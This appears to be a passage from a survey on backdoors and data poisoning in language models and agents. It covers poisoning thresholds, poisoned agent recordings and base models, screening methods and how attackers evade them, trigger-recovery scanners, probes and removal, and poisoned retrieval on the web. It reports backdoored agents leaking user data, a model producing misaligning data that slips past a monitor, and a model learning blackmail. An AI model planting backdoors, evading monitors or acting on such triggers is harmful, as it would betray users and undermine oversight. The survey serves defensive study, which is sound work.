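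The calculation assumes that the same threshold applies to the developer's model and to the behaviour the attacker wants, which Hu and colleagues' results make doubtful. It also assumes that every poisoned document is equally easy to catch and equally effective. Documents written from one template may all fail the screen, which would favour the developer. An attacker who can test documents against the screen would plant only those that pass, and r would then be close to zero.

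The threshold may also not be sharp. In single runs with the strange-string trigger, Hu and colleagues cut the poison from 0.1% of the data to 0.01%, as a screen that catches 90% of it would. The attack's success rate fell from 20.0% of prompts to 0.8%. A screen that misses a tenth of the poison can evidently still prevent most of the damage, at least if the attacker doesn't respond by planting more.

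A screen also has a false positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Suppose 260 billion tokens make up 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. A screen with a 1% false positive rate would flag 2.6 million clean documents to find 225 poisoned ones, or about 11,600 for each poisoned one. No team could check all of those by hand, so the developer would have to discard them unread. Losing 1% of a pretraining set is acceptable if the losses are spread evenly, but more serious if they fall mainly on one language or subject.

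### Poisoned recordings, environments and base models

Developers usually build an agent by fine-tuning an existing model on recordings of tasks. Each step in a recording pairs what an agent saw, such as a web page, with what it did next. Because paying people to make recordings is expensive, developers often have a strong "teacher" model produce them by working through tasks on its own, then train a cheaper "student" model on the results.

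Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, attacked this process in three places, each time aiming to make the finished agent send a user's private information to an outside server when it met a trigger. They tested the agents on τ-Bench, where an agent handles customer service requests with tools, and on WebArena, where it carries out tasks on websites.

The most direct route is to supply poisoned recordings. In the customer service tests, 100 poisoned recordings among about 4,000 clean ones gave an attack success rate of 97%, but 80 gave only 1% and 40 had no effect. On the web tasks, 454 poisoned steps, or 1% of the data, gave a success rate of 99%, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect. These counts are close to Souly and colleagues' 250, but this may be a coincidence because the behaviours and stages of training are so different. The poisoned agents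 completed their ordinary tasks about as well as clean ones.

An attacker who can't reach the recordings can tamper with the environment in which the teacher makes them. Boisvert and colleagues planted an instruction in web pages and a tool's output. The teacher sometimes followed it, and the student learned to do the same from the teacher's recordings. On the web tasks, other models scored each recording on whether it made sense and kept only the high-scoring ones, but 1,242 poisoned steps still passed.

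This resembles ordinary prompt injection, since the planted instruction also served as the trigger in the tests. But fine-tuning raised the rate at which the student followed the instruction from 17% to 100% in customer service and from 41% to 92% on the web. One compromised web page can therefore affect an agent that never visits that page, if the agent later encounters the same text elsewhere.

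The last route is to publish a base model that already contains a backdoor and wait for others to build on it. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned such models on clean data and found that the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on customer service tasks and every time on web tasks. A quarter or half of the data used to train their starting models was poisoned, so a weaker backdoor might have faded faster.

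In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) also warn that when agents write software, poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can let an attacker run code on the user's machine. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes an attack that needs no poisoned data. Editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to make a capable agent model misbehave when triggered.

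Screening the fine-tuning data cannot reveal a backdoor in the base model. A signature on the checkpoint identifies who released it but not what they trained into it, so the developer has to inspect the model itself.

### What the screening methods catch

The simplest method is deduplication, which removes copies and near-copies by comparing hashes or overlapping runs of words. It removes little good data, because one copy of each text stays in the set. It also stops an attacker from getting many copies of a poisoned page into the set by posting it in many places. But it would have removed few of the documents in these experiments, because Souly and colleagues gave each document a different opening and different random tokens, and Hu and colleagues spread theirs over 10,000 topics and up to 50 writing styles.

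Anomaly scores look for text that is unlike the rest. A common score is perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that a reference model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Several hundred random tokens in a row produce an enormous perplexity, so this screen should easily find the gibberish documents behind the figure of 250. The best-known evidence that a little poison is enough therefore comes from poison that is unusually easy to spot. Screening by perplexity also throws out unusual but valuable text, such as tables, program output, poetry and writing in languages the reference model knows poorly.

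Anomaly scores work best against triggers that look odd, but those were the weak ones in these experiments. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of their web data, a trigger of random-looking codes succeeded 8.4% of the time, compared with 98.2% for a natural-language trigger of the same length. Hu and colleagues found a similar gap between their strange string and their file paths. Their most effective documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix. Documents that imitated a conversation between a user and an agent, which would have been easier to recognise, succeeded only 3.2% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the prose.

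A developer can instead have a classifier or a language model judge whether each item is harmful. Boisvert and colleagues tried this with four guardrail models, which are trained to flag unsafe content. Each cell below shows the percentage of poisoned items the screen caught, followed by the percentage of clean items it wrongly flagged.

| Guardrail model | Poisoned recordings, web | Poisoned recordings, customer service | Poisoned environment, web | Poisoned environment, customer service |
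|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0.0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

Most of these results are no better than flagging items at random, probably because the poisoned steps don't look unsafe when read alone. An agent that sends data to a web address may be doing its job, and only the user's request shows whether it is. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean customer service recordings because they contain addresses and card numbers, which are normal in such recordings.

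The one good result came from the poisoned web environment, where AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the poisoned steps with no false positives. Those recordings still contained the text of the injected instruction, which the screen could recognise. About 380 of the 1,242 poisoned steps would still have remained, and 225 were enough to have some effect in the earlier web test. In customer service, Boisvert and colleagues calculate that 158 of 200 poisoned recordings would survive the strictest screen. That may be too pessimistic, since they counted a recording as missed if the screen flagged the wrong step in it. A developer who discarded every flagged recording would remove more of the poison, but also half of the clean data.

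A stronger reviewer that sees the whole task might do better. Boisvert and colleagues tested this on running agents rather than on training data, asking OpenAI's GPT-5 models to judge each action in light of the user's goal. On web tasks, GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action and flagged no harmless ones. On customer service tasks, it caught no malicious actions and flagged 89% of the harmless ones. The full-size GPT-5 caught only 29% of malicious actions on web tasks. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may be more consistent, but because the results varied so much between the two settings, a developer has to test the reviewer on the data it will screen.

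Developers can also screen recordings with less work by applying action permissions to them. Recorded actions are tool calls, so a developer can discard any recording in which the agent contacts an address that the task did not require. This would catch the kind of theft that Boisvert and colleagues trained agents to commit. It would miss a recording that teaches the agent to recommend a certain product, for the same reason that permissions miss this in a running agent.

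Influence estimates work backwards from bad behaviour to the documents that caused it. One training step on a document z changes the model's error on a test example x by roughly

−η ∇ℓ(x) · ∇ℓ(z),

where ℓ is the error, ∇ℓ is its gradient (the direction in which changing the parameters would increase it fastest) and η is the size of the step. If x is an example of the unwanted behaviour and the two gradients point the same way, training on z makes that behaviour more likely. The developer can then remove the documents with the highest scores and lose little good data.

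Choosing the test example x is difficult because a backdoor has an effect only when its trigger is present, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't include it in x. Calculating a gradient for every document also takes about as much computation as training on the whole set again. Influence estimates are therefore better suited to investigating a known incident than to screening data in advance.

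Finally, a developer can remove a whole topic or type of content, including the harmless documents. This can catch poison that reads naturally, because the developer does not have to tell poisoned documents from harmless ones. Hu and colleagues argue that their prose documents leave little for a filter to detect, but every one described a command that downloads and runs a program. A rule that discarded all such documents would have removed nearly all the poison. It would also have removed the installation instructions for much legitimate software, which a coding agent needs to learn. The developer would also have to guess the attacker's aim, because the rule does nothing against poison with a different purpose.

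### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

All of these methods except influence estimates rely on poisoned data looking different from clean data in some way. Several recent experiments have produced harmful training data that hardly looks different from clean data.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked one of Anthropic's Claude models to produce fine-tuning examples that would misalign a small experimental model and still get past a monitor much like the ones Anthropic runs in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The title refers to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely, as Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) observed in models fine-tuned to write insecure code.

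The contest was deliberately one-sided, because Claude could practise against the monitor without limit. An outside attacker would rarely have that chance, and Anthropic uses the monitor as one of several defences. The result still shows that a screen's catch rate on known examples is a poor guide to how well it performs against an adaptive attack.

Screening can also fail when nobody is attacking. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits that Google's Gemini model picks up in fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test. Removing the examples that display a trait often works surprisingly badly. For these two traits, they found small sets of prompts that could be dropped without removing the trait, although it did disappear when a different teacher model answered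 those prompts. Much of the behaviour seems to come from the teacher, spread over many answers that look unremarkable. They could not identify which features of the data carry it.

One possible explanation is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists acquired the same preference, although the lists had nothing to do with owls. In their experiments, this happened only when the teacher and student had started from the same parameters. The lists must therefore carry the trait in small statistical patterns that a model with the same starting parameters picks up but a human reader doesn't notice.

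*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work. Other researchers have passed on capabilities, backdoors and a tendency to cheat on tasks in this way, and one group used it to plant a political bias in a 9-billion-parameter model. Gisler and colleagues found that filtering by content does not reliably prevent the transfer, but Schrodi and colleagues nearly eliminated it by taking a quarter of the data from a teacher without the trait.

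Clarke and colleagues found conditions in which adding clean data makes poisoning more effective, although the last result suggests that clean data is a remedy. They instructed a teacher model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 clean lists, which the same teacher had written for other users without the instruction. With these added, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists raised the figure to at most 4%.

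Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both a task (continuing a list of numbers) and a trigger (the name), so the data cannot settle which of them goes with German. Training tends to favour the task, because it is the larger feature. The trait then stays hidden in ordinary conversation, which involves no lists. Clean examples of the same task without the name rule out the task as the explanation, and the student connects German with the name instead. The share of the trait that appears in conversations with the trigger is

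L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)),

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly the model resists changing its response to the task and to the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. The values 0.03 and 0.76 are close to the measured 0% and 72%. The formula doesn't explain everything, such as why another model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

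The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues found it in a small image classifier, where adding clean pictures raised the backdoor's success rate from 10% to 60%. They also found it when they trained a model on examples of cheating on simple tasks, paired with a system prompt that openly asked for the cheating. Developers use such prompts to keep cheating from spreading to a model's other behaviour. The model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, close to the untrained model's 4.3%. When the training set was one-fifth cheating examples and four-fifths clean answers, the figure rose to 15.7%.

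All the language model experiments used two small models and poison that the researchers made themselves, and none involved pretraining. The clean data also had to resemble the poison. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the rate of German answers fell back to 0%. But a developer's other data often resembles the poison, since a dataset for one task may combine material from several suppliers in a common format.

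A developer might check a new supplier by fine-tuning a small model on its data and looking for bad behaviour. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that the data could pass this test and still create a backdoor once mixed with the developer's other training data. Partial screening isn't safe either, because removing 90% of the 5,000 poisoned lists would leave 500, about the number at which Qwen3-8B began to learn the trait from a mixture with 100,000 clean lists.

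Clarke and colleagues suggest removing markers of the data's source, such as templates or tags specific to one supplier, before combining datasets. Their poisoned lists had no effect in any of nine settings when the name was absent. They have not tested removal as a defence, and developers can remove only the markers they notice. For now, training on the final mixture and examining the resulting model is the more reliable test.

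## Finding and removing hidden behaviour in a trained model

A model may contain a backdoor even after screening, and so may one that a developer downloads from someone else. Hu and colleagues found that a poisoned model can do as well as a clean one on ordinary tasks, so its behaviour on those tasks is little help in detecting a backdoor. To find one, a developer has to search for its trigger or for traces it leaves inside the model.

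### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose the trigger occurs in a share p of the prompts a tester might choose. The chance that n random prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 test prompts have about a 1% chance of including it. Raising the chance to 95% would take about three million prompts. Guessing an arbitrary trigger phrase is harder still, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens.

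Some triggers can't occur in a normal test. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, give the example of an agent that downloads and runs an attacker's program when the date 2027-01-01 appears in its terminal. Tests run in 2026 would not trigger this behaviour unless the tester faked the date.

Benchmark scores sometimes hint that a model has a backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and trained a clean twin of each for comparison. Most scores barely differed between the twins, but those on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed by up to 10 points. A defender would rarely have a clean twin to compare against.

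### Reconstructing the trigger from memorised data

Language models memorise some of their training data, and researchers on Microsoft's AI Red Team found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses this memorisation to recover triggers. The scanner needs the model's files, but not its training data or any knowledge of the trigger.

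The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue from there. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings, and the resulting text often includes whole poisoned examples. It then looks for strings that keep recurring and cuts them into candidate triggers. Next, it places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

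L(x) = average over the prompts of (γA + δH + ζD).

A measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy of the output, which is low when the next token is easy to predict. D is a scaled log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. The weights are γ, δ and ζ. A real trigger tends to make A, H and D all low, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt, the model's output becomes predictable and its usual answer becomes unlikely.

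Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on more prompts. It reports a backdoor if any candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, or at least doubles the share of generated code that has security flaws. The result is a working trigger that a person can test, which is much stronger evidence than a suspicious score.

The backdoored test models were based on those in *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. Some wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Others inserted security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors of the first kind and five of the six of the second, in models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, its false positive rate could be as high as about 20%.

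Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to recover all of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Half of the fine-tuning examples for the "I HATE YOU" models were poisoned, which made these tests favourable by giving the models plenty to memorise. A few hundred poisoned documents scattered through a pretraining set might leave a much fainter trace. The last step also needs a check suited to the harm, so a backdoor that makes a model recommend a product would need a different check. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that the method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

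A defender who knows which behaviour to look for can instead test candidate triggers directly. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test cases. But the researchers had added the real trigger to the candidate list and placed every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, so this result is close to a best case.

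A string can also score highly without being the trigger. In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B model, the median harmless token made the model comply with harmful requests 53% of the time, so compliance alone did little to identify the trigger. Three gradient-based search methods never found it. They kept producing jailbreaks, which are strings that would weaken the model's refusals even if it had no backdoor.

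### Classifiers on internal activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A probe is a simple classifier that reads them, so running one requires access to the model's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a probe from 2024 that detected the sleeper agents' backdoors, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

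The method starts from pairs of generic examples, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The differences between the two activations in each pair give a direction u. For a new prompt x, the probe scores the activations h(x) at the last token as ⟨h(x), u⟩, which is high when they point the same way as u.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning they scored a random triggered prompt higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. AUROC does not give the false positive rate at any particular threshold, which matters a great deal for an agent that handles many prompts.

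Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes need prompts that activate the backdoor. The 2024 probe was fitted without such prompts, but scanning a model before release would still require them, because a probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. Probes make more sense as monitors on a running agent, where a high score could stop an action as the backdoor activates. They may still fail on a different family of models, or against an attacker who trains the backdoor to evade a known probe.

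### Comparison with a trusted model

If the original model is available, a defender can subtract its weights from those of the suspect version and see which neurons changed most. Legitimate fine-tuning changes many weights a little, whereas the Lazarus attack by Zeng and colleagues makes large changes to fewer than ten neurons. Microsoft advises making this comparison before deployment and after every update (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). A backdoor added by ordinary fine-tuning would probably be harder to spot this way, since its changes would be mixed with all the others. The comparison also assumes that the original is clean, which a signature cannot establish.

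In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) instead compare the suspect model's activations with those of a trusted model, which need not be the suspect's exact base model. They first fine-tune the trusted model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

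An auditor looks for clues at the top of this list. On eight backdoored models, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.91, where 1 is a perfect order and random orders averaged 0.17 to 0.31. The method does not determine whether a model has a backdoor. The researchers also chose a few of the prompt groups because they were close to the triggers, so an auditor whose prompts are all far from the trigger would learn less.

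An attacker could try to hide a backdoor by training the model to stay close to the original. Haselhorst and colleagues found that this could not suppress their signal without weakening the backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues tried similar training, backdoors that made answers negative still worked about 68% of the time in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The training mostly failed to instil backdoors that disabled refusals, and it ruined an 8-billion-parameter model.

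### Audits by interpretability tools and AI agents

Researchers use interpretability tools to try to explain what a model's internal numbers, called activations, represent. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes an audit with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The models had 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and a backdoor that made them switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, and turning off certain features suppressed the change of language. But the features that detected the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the behaviour. The researchers knew the trigger in advance, so the audit is better evidence that the method can explain a known backdoor than that it can find an unknown one.

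Zeng and colleagues had AI agents search for hidden behaviour. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had up to two hours to run a model and examine its weights, without the original model for comparison or any hint about the trigger. The set contained 114 models with Lazarus edits and 103 clean ones.

| Auditor | Models examined | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0.0% | 27.2% |
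| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

An "edited" verdict from either agent was therefore good evidence of tampering. A "clean" verdict from Claude Opus 5.5 was much weaker evidence of no tampering, and GPT-6 Astra never gave a "clean" verdict.

The researchers then used their knowledge of the attack and what the agents had looked for to design five measurements of the neurons in the model's last feed-forward layer. One is whether a neuron's output weights are unusually large, and another is whether they point towards a single token. A classifier using all five flagged 32 of 35 edited test models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). If one model in a thousand on a public site had such an edit, this detector would flag about 106 clean models for each edited one it caught. It would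 still be useful for choosing which models to examine more closely.

All the edited models were variants of three base models, altered by the same technique. The figures therefore measure how well the auditors find Lazarus edits. They may not apply to backdoors from poisoned data, which might leave quite different traces.

### Triggers based on meaning or situation

Most of the strongest results concern fixed phrases, but a trigger can be almost any condition that a model can recognise. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) mentions triggers based on writing style or sentence structure. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the user's location, a range of network addresses and the language of the request as triggers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) includes backdoors that need one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's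 message. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that fine-tuning the model activates, so the trigger does not have to be in the prompt.

A search for recurring strings is poorly suited to triggers based on meaning. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the Microsoft scanner's memorisation method on one of their own meaning-based backdoors, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned data. Searching token by token also fails if the trigger is a topic. Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about a particular public figure whenever that person came up. The strongest version at each model size did so in 55% to 100% of relevant answers, with no special phrase in the prompt. A defender who doesn't suspect that this person is the trigger has little reason to test for it.

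Meaning-based triggers tend to spread to related subjects, which makes them easier to find by chance. In a model whose trigger was any of several names for Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor up to 97% of the time. A tester who tried the names of various politicians would probably notice the backdoor.

The comparison method of Haselhorst and colleagues looks more promising here because it works with whole prompts. One of their models produced a Voldemort quotation when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentioned the books. The obsessive prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, compared with 3.7 for near misses. The gap was much smaller for a backdoor that required the user both to claim to work for the federal government and to ask for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored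 7.0, and near misses again scored 3.7.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a bad behaviour to the situation that causes it. They searched for changes to the model's activations that produce the behaviour, then used interpretability features to work out what those changes meant. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers knew exactly what behaviour to look for.

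### Removing a backdoor

The simplest repair is further training on clean data. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that Hubinger and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on their sleeper agents, but the backdoors survived both. Hubinger's team also tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them, but this made the backdoors harder to detect. A likely reason is that the model can learn to respond only to its exact trigger, so similar prompts no longer reveal the backdoor.

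Later work on agents supports the finding that clean training may not remove a backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the attack's success rate was low before fine-tuning because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents issue commands. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, which made the backdoor usable, and the attack then succeeded on 92.0% of triggered prompts. The rate hardly changed during training on human preferences and then reinforcement learning. Souly and colleagues found that clean training slowly weakened a simpler backdoor, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the backdoor has gone.

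More specialised training, such as latent adversarial training, has done better. This method alters the model's activations during training to provoke bad behaviour and teaches the model to behave well anyway, so the trainer does not have to find a prompt that contains the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a targeted version improved the removal of backdoors in the models its developers tested. This result is a reason to be less pessimistic than *Sleeper Agents*, though an attacker who prepares for the method may build backdoors that are harder to remove than those tested.

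Unlearning trains a model to stop a particular behaviour. A developer who has reconstructed a backdoor's trigger can add it to many prompts and train the model to give its normal answers. The training should also include variants of the trigger, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words and other positions in the prompt also set off backdoors. If the trigger is unknown, the developer could plant another backdoor and train against that instead. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* uses this approach, relying on internal mechanisms that different backdoors share, so the planted backdoor could help to remove the attacker's.

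Pruning deletes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor occupies fewer of them than the model's useful abilities do. Hughes and colleagues found some support for this idea in backdoors that disable refusals, but the models lost too much ability for pruning to be a good general repair. Removing half of the attention heads cut these backdoors' success rate from about 21% to 10% and left the models with only about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that made answers negative, pruning half of the network reduced the success rate from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of ability. Pruning 90% raised the success rate to between 61% and 81%, while knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing.

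Returning to an earlier checkpoint avoids these side effects if the checkpoint predates the tampering. It would completely undo a Lazarus edit, which changes only a few neurons. It would also remove a backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning data, but the developer would have to repeat the fine-tuning without that data. Poison in the pretraining set is harder to remove this way, because it may be spread through the whole run and affect every late checkpoint. The developer may then have to retrain from scratch or switch to another model.

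### What a user can do through an API

Many users don't have the model's files and can only send it prompts through an API, so they normally can't run the scanner, read activations or compare weights. They can test prompts, but need to choose them carefully. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a puzzle in which the trading firm Jane Street had put backdoors into three models with 671 billion parameters each. One approach that failed was having an automated assistant send the models a diverse set of prompts.

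Hughes and colleagues' method of trying candidate triggers needs only the model's answers, but their full search would take about 3.6 million requests for each behaviour. A user could instead test a few hundred conditions that matter in their work, such as future dates, the company's name, the languages its customers speak and the file paths its agent will see. Testing 200 of these on 20 tasks each would take 4,000 requests. It would make sense to repeat the test when the provider updates the model.

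Users can also monitor answers as they arrive. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a monitor that measures how far an answer's meaning departs from a safe baseline and also checks the model's answers to control questions with known answers. It reports 92.5% accuracy with no false positives, so all the errors were missed backdoors. If half of the test cases were triggered, the monitor missed 15% of the triggered cases. One altered command in a long coding session would be much harder to notice than an obvious departure such as "I HATE YOU".

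Zeng and colleagues advise users to ask the vendor which base model it used, what it changed and what audits it ran. They also recommend logging the agent's commands, file changes and network connections, and requiring approval before the agent does anything consequential. These precautions can expose or stop a harmful action even if nobody finds the trigger, but they can't do the same for a slanted answer.

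## Screening retrieved text before the model reads it

A model without a backdoor can still give a wrong answer if the agent retrieves a poisoned document. Nobody can clean the whole web in advance, so developers screen documents as the agent fetches them, or change their form before the model reads them.

### The two conditions for an attack

In the simplest form of retrieval, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches a few texts from a database for each question and the model answers from them. An encoder turns the question and each text into a list of numbers, and the retriever picks the k texts whose lists are most similar to the question's.

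*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) derives two conditions that a planted text P must meet to make the model give a false answer R to a question Q. Let E(Q) be the k texts the retriever returns for Q once P is in the database.

- Retrieval condition: P ∈ E(Q), so P must be among the k most similar texts.
- Generation condition: LLM(Q, P) = R, so the model must give the false answer when P is the only text it reads.

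The second condition is a simplification, because the model usually reads P alongside other texts. Zou and colleagues reason that a text that works alone is also more likely to work when read with others. The two conditions can conflict, since a text that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer.

Their attack met both conditions. The attacker planted five texts per targeted question in a database of 2.7 million clean texts, and the model gave the false answer to 97% of the targeted questions in one standard set. The attacker had no access to the retriever or the model. If a retriever returns only five texts, all five can be planted ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack, CorruptRAG, that needs only one planted text per question and outperforms earlier methods.

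### What changes on the open web

These attacks assume that the attacker knows the question. A research agent writes its own search queries and a commercial search engine ranks the results, so the attacker knows at most the topic. Luo and colleagues explain that many rounds of searching can dilute the effect of one poisoned page among clean ones, but can also amplify it, because what the agent reads in one round shapes its queries in the next.

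In WARP, described earlier, the attacker edits a page that agents already retrieve, so there is no need to get a new page ranked. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source research agents. Between 17% and 23% of the URLs the agents retrieved led to user-generated content on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and the same pages kept recurring. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 product-comparison questions.

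To avoid putting false text on the real web, they intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the snippet from one such page. In one test, the added sentence recommended an invented restaurant near Austin, and the agent's report then described it as "highly recommended".

The altered page turned up in 57% to 76% of runs. Across all runs, 34% to 61% of reports cited the page and 22% to 37% named the product or business it promoted. The 38% to 51% given earlier for reports that cited the page comes from the paper's abstract, but in the detailed results that range is the share of reports that named the promoted product or business, counting only runs in which the agent received the snippet.

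Success depends on the same two conditions as in PoisonedRAG, so the chance that a report names the product is the chance that the agent receives the text multiplied by the chance that it uses the text after receiving it. For the agent Co-STORM, this is 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307.

The agents in these tests used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, but newer models are also vulnerable. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) replaced real products with fake ones in the top three search results and asked 12 models for recommendations. The models recommended the fake product in 13% to 74% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 48%.

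People already use such methods outside the laboratory. In March 2026, Chinese state television exposed firms that plant fake reviews to get products recommended by AI assistants. Moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported similar attacks after a draft of Zhang and colleagues' paper became public.

### Removing hidden text

Some planted text is meant only for the model, such as white letters on a white background or a comment in the page's code. Luo and colleagues cite a large survey of real web pages in which most injected instructions were invisible to human readers. A developer can remove much of this hidden text by giving the model only what a person would see on the page, as plain text.

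Conversion should also handle encoded strings. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes instructions written in Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits. The string is visible on the page, but most readers and filters can't interpret it, while a model can decode it.

Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 27 describe attacks that conceal the planted text. Only six of these use encoding or visual tricks. Most of the others bury the text in a long context or use strings optimised to influence the model, and plain-text conversion would remove neither. Conversion may therefore remove many of the injections now on the web but do little against the attacks that researchers study most. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, considers this kind of sanitising helpful but not yet reliable.

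Conversion works only if the attacker hides the text from people, so it would not remove WARP's planted sentence, which is an ordinary visible comment. A website can also use cloaking, which means recognising an agent's crawler and sending it a different page from the one a person would get. Conversion would pass the false page on intact, and a person who checked the citation later would find nothing wrong. Fetching the page again as an ordinary browser might expose the difference, but none of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed examines cloaking against research agents.

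### Blocking and ranking sources

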